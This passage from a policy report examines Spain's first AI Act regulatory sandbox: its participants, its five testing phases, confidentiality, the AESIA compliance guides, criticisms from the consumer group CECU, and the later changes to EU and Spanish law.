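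Later changes to the law have weakened the case further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component and clarified that systems intended solely for "user assistance" do not have a safety function. It also moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The law firm Steptoe explains that only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to machinery, and that the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, concludes that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery.

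Airbus, like any company that builds an assistant on another firm's model, could still learn a good deal about documentation and oversight from the trial. But Airbus was the sandbox's only machinery participant, and its assistant was a poor test of how the Act applies to a machine. An industrial robot that stops when its camera detects a person would have been a better test.

### Medical devices and diagnostics

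The three medical systems count as high-risk under the product route because they are devices that an outside body must assess. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not apply to them because it covers only systems listed in Annex III.

Tucuvi's software monitors patients through phone calls made by LOLA, a conversational AI assistant. If LOLA misinterprets a patient's report of a new symptom, a doctor may not learn of it in time. Bit&Brain's CL@UDIA collects several kinds of data from wearable devices and helps to treat and prevent sleep problems. Under the medical devices regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, which requires outside assessment. Both systems seem to belong to these classes, though the ministry did not publish their classifications. CL@UDIA would have a weaker claim to being high-risk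 if it gave only general advice on sleeping well, because it might then not be a medical device.

MoGIA-MetCare, from Made of Genes, combines a person's medical history with laboratory and genetic markers to estimate the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes and obesity. The in vitro diagnostics regulation generally puts human genetic testing in class C, the second-highest of its four risk classes, and class C tests also require outside assessment. A wrong result could falsely reassure someone who needs treatment or worry someone who does not.

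Unlike machinery, medical devices remain fully under the Act's high-risk requirements. But the European Commission can now limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, so Tucuvi, Bit&Brain and Made of Genes may eventually have fewer documents to prepare than they did in the trial.

### The companies involved

The twelve systems involved more than twelve organisations because providers could apply with partners. In April 2025 the Ministry for Digital Transformation expected up to 18 SMEs and 6 startups from across Spain, including one French entity, at the sandbox's first meeting. Fourteen months later, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the ministry's Spanish statement on the closing event, used the same numbers for the applicants, attributing the 44 applications to 18 SMEs, 6 startups and a French company.

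The April version is more plausible. SEDIA named 40 different providers in its final resolution, far more than 25, and they included Airbus, Banco de Sabadell and the Galician Health Service, which are neither SMEs nor startups. If the 24 small firms were participants, they would average two per system, well within the call's limit of five. That count was still a forecast of attendance, not a record of who did the work. The ministry did not name the partner firms or the French entity in either statement, so outsiders cannot tell which small companies worked with Airbus or Adevinta.

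## How the testing was organised and what it produced

Eleven of the twelve systems finished the trial. The main public result is a set of 16 guides to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. SEDIA promised participants permanent confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how well any system met the requirements or how much work that took.

### The five phases

In its January 2025 slides, SEDIA divided the trial into training, analysis, adaptation, self-assessment and monitoring phases. The examples below show how each phase might apply to Adevinta's InfoJobs system, which ranks job applicants. They are hypothetical because Adevinta's actual work in the sandbox is confidential.

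The trial began with training on the draft guides. SEDIA planned a course on each guide, by video or in person, and masterclasses by outside experts. Adevinta's staff might have learned which events a high-risk system has to log and what a recruiter must know to oversee a ranking.

The second phase was a diagnosis of where each system fell short of the Act. The provider then wrote an adaptation plan with its partners and any deployers, and agreed it with SEDIA. The plan set out the changes, the people who would make them, the effort required and a calendar with weekly goals. For example, if the diagnosis showed that InfoJobs stored every ranking but not the version of the software that produced it, Adevinta's plan would assign an engineer to add the version number to the logs by a certain date.

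Providers had about six months to carry out their plans. They worked in their own technical environments, in short development cycles that included tests with users. For example, Adevinta might have added an explanation to each match and then checked whether recruiters noticed when the system ranked a good candidate too low. If recruiters followed the ranking anyway, the explanation would not have given them real oversight, and Adevinta would have had to try something else.

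The provider also had to report on the system's gender impact. For InfoJobs, that could mean comparing how often equally qualified women and men appear among the top candidates.

In the fourth phase, the provider assessed its system against each guide, signed a declaration of compliance and submitted its technical documentation, which SEDIA and AESIA examined. The plan also included a simulated conformity assessment by AESIA or other bodies, and AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) confirms that these simulations took place. They covered documentation and governance, such as data traceability and human oversight, and technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. For example, an assessor looking at InfoJobs could have picked one vacancy and tried to work out from the logs why an applicant came 150th out of 200.

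The simulation mattered because a provider that assesses its own work has a reason to be lenient. But AESIA did not say how many systems had problems at this point, or how serious they were.

In the last phase, each provider submitted a post-market monitoring plan. SEDIA had 30 working days to assess the plan, and the provider then carried it out while staying in contact with SEDIA. Adevinta, for example, might have checked each month whether the rankings were getting worse as job titles changed. The trial was to last 12 or 13 months in total, so this phase could cover a few months at most. An employer may need a year or more to learn whether the people it hired were good choices, so the trial was too short to show much about the long-term effects of recruitment software.

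### Advisers, incidents and confidentiality

The decree that founded the sandbox created a group of unpaid expert advisers, who could come from universities, professional bodies, other associations or business. They helped participants during the adaptation phase. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation, SEDIA published their appointments on 10 June 2025, almost six weeks after the final selection. At the time, officials expected the trial to end in December, so the advisers had about as long as the adaptation phase alone was supposed to take.

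Sector supervisors also took part. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) lists AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency. The Bank of Spain was an obvious choice for Dedomena's credit scoring, and the data protection agency for Herta's facial recognition. The ministry gave these only as examples, but none is a health regulator, even though three of the twelve systems were medical.

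Participants could also learn from each other at joint meetings, which SEDIA could open to the European Commission and other member states. The Commission's AI Office attended the first meeting in April 2025 and the closing event.

SEDIA had a channel for reporting serious incidents and could remove a participant early. Participants had agreed to answer SEDIA's questions and cooperate in every phase.

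Strict confidentiality makes a company more likely to show officials a high error rate, because competitors and customers will not read about it. But it also means that a job applicant cannot find out whether the InfoJobs ranking treated women and men equally in the tests, and a city considering Herta's software cannot see its error rates. SEDIA had no plan to publish the participants' evaluation reports.

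### Practice, not certification

The Ministry for Digital Transformation had warned applicants that finishing the sandbox would not certify that a system complied with the AI Act. The declaration of compliance had no legal effect outside the trial, so Adevinta will still have to assess InfoJobs properly before the high-risk duties apply.

The Ministry for Digital Transformation was less careful with its wording when it closed the trial. Its English statement and one Spanish version called the last phase "verification of compliance with the AI Act", while another Spanish version called it support for compliance. "Support" is the better description, because a customer who read "verification" could easily think that the government had approved the eleven systems.

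Spain's AI sandbox had participants follow rules early, so officials could learn whether the requirements were clear and how a company might meet them. Many other regulatory sandboxes relax rules. A financial supervisor, for example, might let a startup offer a new payment service to a few hundred customers before it has the usual licence, to see whether the service is safe and whether the licensing rules need to change. Officials in Spain could not learn much about what would happen if the requirements were looser.

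Hidalgo (2026), director of AI at the Spanish digital industry association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* for a permanent, shared European system of sandboxes that would improve support for companies without relaxing the rules.

### The guides

AESIA published the 16 guides in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, thirteen cover technical requirements, including risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity, and the last contains checklists for each obligation. The guides vary in detail so that a small company can start with the basics.

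AESIA's guides are not binding and are meant to help providers until European standards bodies finish the harmonised standards, which will turn the Act's general requirements into detailed technical specifications. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The guides give no such presumption, although they would be a reasonable starting point for a provider's documentation.

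The ministry and AESIA presented the guides as the result of the sandbox. Participants had trained on draft versions, so the trial gave officials a chance to find unclear or unrealistic instructions. But neither body explained what the trial had changed. If twelve providers had misunderstood the same instruction on data quality, for example, reporting it would help readers and provide good evidence that the testing had improved the guides.

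### Plan and outcome

| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 12 | 11 finished |
| End of the trial | December 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
| Guides | After the trial | December 2025, six months before the closing event |
| Results report | Promised in January 2025 | No separate report announced at the closing event |
| Cost | About €4.3 million | About €4.3 million |

The ministry did not name the twelfth system in its closing statements or explain why the system did not finish. In December 2025 it still listed all twelve original providers as having taken part. It has not mentioned a replacement, and a new participant joining at that stage would have missed the training and most of the adaptation work.

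The company's reason for leaving matters more than its name. If a small company left because the requirements took too much staff time, that would be one of the most useful findings of the trial, but we would learn little about the AI Act if it left because it had stopped selling the product. The ministry could probably have given the reason without revealing anything confidential about the system.

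The trial ended about six months after the official estimate of December 2025, but that estimate did not fit the length of 12 to 13 months given in SEDIA's slides. Participants had no confirmed place until 30 April 2025, so a trial of that length would have ended in May 2026 at the latest, only a couple of weeks before the closing event. December 2025 makes more sense as a target for the first stage, which ended with the declaration of compliance.

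The ministry had said on its web page that the guides would appear once the sandbox was finished, but they came out earlier. Early publication helped companies preparing for the Act, but the first versions could not include lessons from the last six months of the trial, when participants were probably working on post-market monitoring.

In one Spanish version of its closing statement, the Ministry for Digital Transformation reported an investment of about €4.3 million from the EU-funded recovery plan. The European Commission gave the same amount as the budget in June 2022, almost three years before testing began, so it may be the original budget and not a final account of spending. The ministry gave no breakdown, which makes the cost hard to check. Dividing the total by the eleven systems that finished gives about €390,000 each, but this is a poor guide to the cost of advising a company because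 it includes the work on the guides and leaves out the hours that the providers' own staff spent.

SEDIA had also promised a report on the sandbox's results. Under the founding decree, the report was expected to include good practices and conclusions. When the guides came out, the Ministry for Digital Transformation said they contained the trial's conclusions. At the closing event, AESIA said it would publish and promote the guides and good practices from the programme, but the ministry announced no separate results report.

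The guides contain instructions for providers and are not a good substitute for a results report. Such a report could have covered which requirements took the most work, where small companies struggled, and how often SEDIA disagreed with a provider's self-assessment. It could have done so for the group as a whole, without identifying anyone. Anyone planning a similar sandbox would need this information to decide how many advisers to recruit and how much time to allow.

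### What critics wanted

Many of these gaps were predictable. In May 2023, during the consultation on the draft decree, the Spanish consumer federation CECU (2023) objected that a single announcement at the end of the tests would not let the public scrutinise them properly. It wanted civil society to take part at several points during the tests. It also complained that the government had cited urgency to justify too short a comment period, despite having announced the project almost a year earlier.

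CECU welcomed the draft's inclusion of public bodies as well as companies, and its rule that participants still had to pass any separate assessment required by sector law. But it disagreed with self-assessment as a way of checking high-risk systems, both in the sandbox and in the AI Act. The simulated assessments partly address this objection, since someone other than the provider looked at the evidence.

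For listed uses, the decree added the condition that the system's output be relevant to a decision. CECU argued that this condition was unnecessary and would make classification uncertain. The government kept it, and SEDIA later cited the decree's definition when it refused nine applications.

CECU also worried that Spain would test systems that the EU was about to ban. The draft's list of high-risk uses included tools for police to detect emotions or predict whether someone would commit a crime, and members of the European Parliament wanted to prohibit both. The long delay removed most of this problem, because the final Act had settled the prohibitions before the call opened, and SEDIA selected no system for law enforcement. CECU also objected to remote biometric identification in public places, which the final Act permits for some purposes, and this objection still applied to Herta's BioSurveillance.

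CECU wanted every participant to study how its system might affect fundamental rights, but the final decree's list of requirements does not include such a study. The gender report covered only part of the subject. A credit scoring system, for example, can also disadvantage people because of their age, disability or nationality.

CECU's strongest criticism was about who had a say in the sandbox. Under the draft, only public authorities and international bodies could join the committee that monitored it. Expert advisers could come from associations, but their job was to help participants, not to choose them or write the guides. CECU wanted a role for consumers and for groups that the systems might harm.

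Outside groups could have commented on the draft guides, which contain no trade secrets. A jobseekers' organisation, for example, could have commented on the draft guide to transparency without seeing any of Adevinta's code. There is a reasonable case for keeping outsiders away from individual systems, because companies would share less if a campaign group were present. In December 2025 the ministry credited experts and public authorities with helping, but mentioned no consumer or affected group.

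CECU also asked what should happen to a system after a serious incident, and what would happen to systems whose providers withdrew. The second question now applies to one system, which did not finish. Its provider can keep selling it under existing law because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

Even a full results report would leave doubt about whether other companies would get similar results. The twelve providers volunteered, and SEDIA chose them partly for innovation and the quality of their technical reports. They then received months of free advice. A ten-person company with only the guides might do much worse. SEDIA could have tested this by giving the guides to a few rejected applicants and seeing how far they got without advisers.

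### The new dates, the AI bill and later calls

The rules changed soon after the trial closed. In April 2026, AESIA was still telling companies to prepare for 2 August 2026, the original date for most high-risk duties, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect six days before that date and gave Adevinta and other providers of Annex III systems sixteen more months to comply.

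AESIA had promised to update the guides once the EU approved the Omnibus. The December 2025 versions call for care because they came out before the new dates, the narrower definition of a safety component and the separate treatment of machinery. A company like Airbus would be affected most.

Spain also plans to change the legal basis for its sandboxes. The government approved an AI bill on 26 May 2026, and the lower house of parliament published it on 12 June. The *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) would repeal the 2023 decree and make AESIA responsible for the sandbox that the AI Act requires of every member state. In June the bill was before the economy committee, and members had until the end of the month to propose amendments.

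Other authorities could open sandboxes, but only within their own field of supervision. For example, the data protection agency could run one for most biometric identification systems, and the Bank of Spain could run one for banks' credit scoring systems. The government reasons that companies need advice that matches how supervisors will later enforce the law. However, companies may be less willing to tell an authority about their problems if it can fine them. The AI Act reduces this risk by protecting participants from fines under the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

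The bill would deal with some of the first trial's weaknesses. An authority would have to show that it had enough resources for its sandbox and publish a report every year. It would also have to involve the authorities responsible for policy in the sector and, where relevant, those that protect fundamental rights. That would bring in more public bodies, but the bill's article on sandboxes doesn't provide for consumer groups to take part.

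At the closing event, AESIA announced plans for new calls under the bill. These depend on parliament passing the bill, because the 2023 decree reached its 36-month limit by 10 November 2026 and SEDIA cannot use it to repeat the first call.
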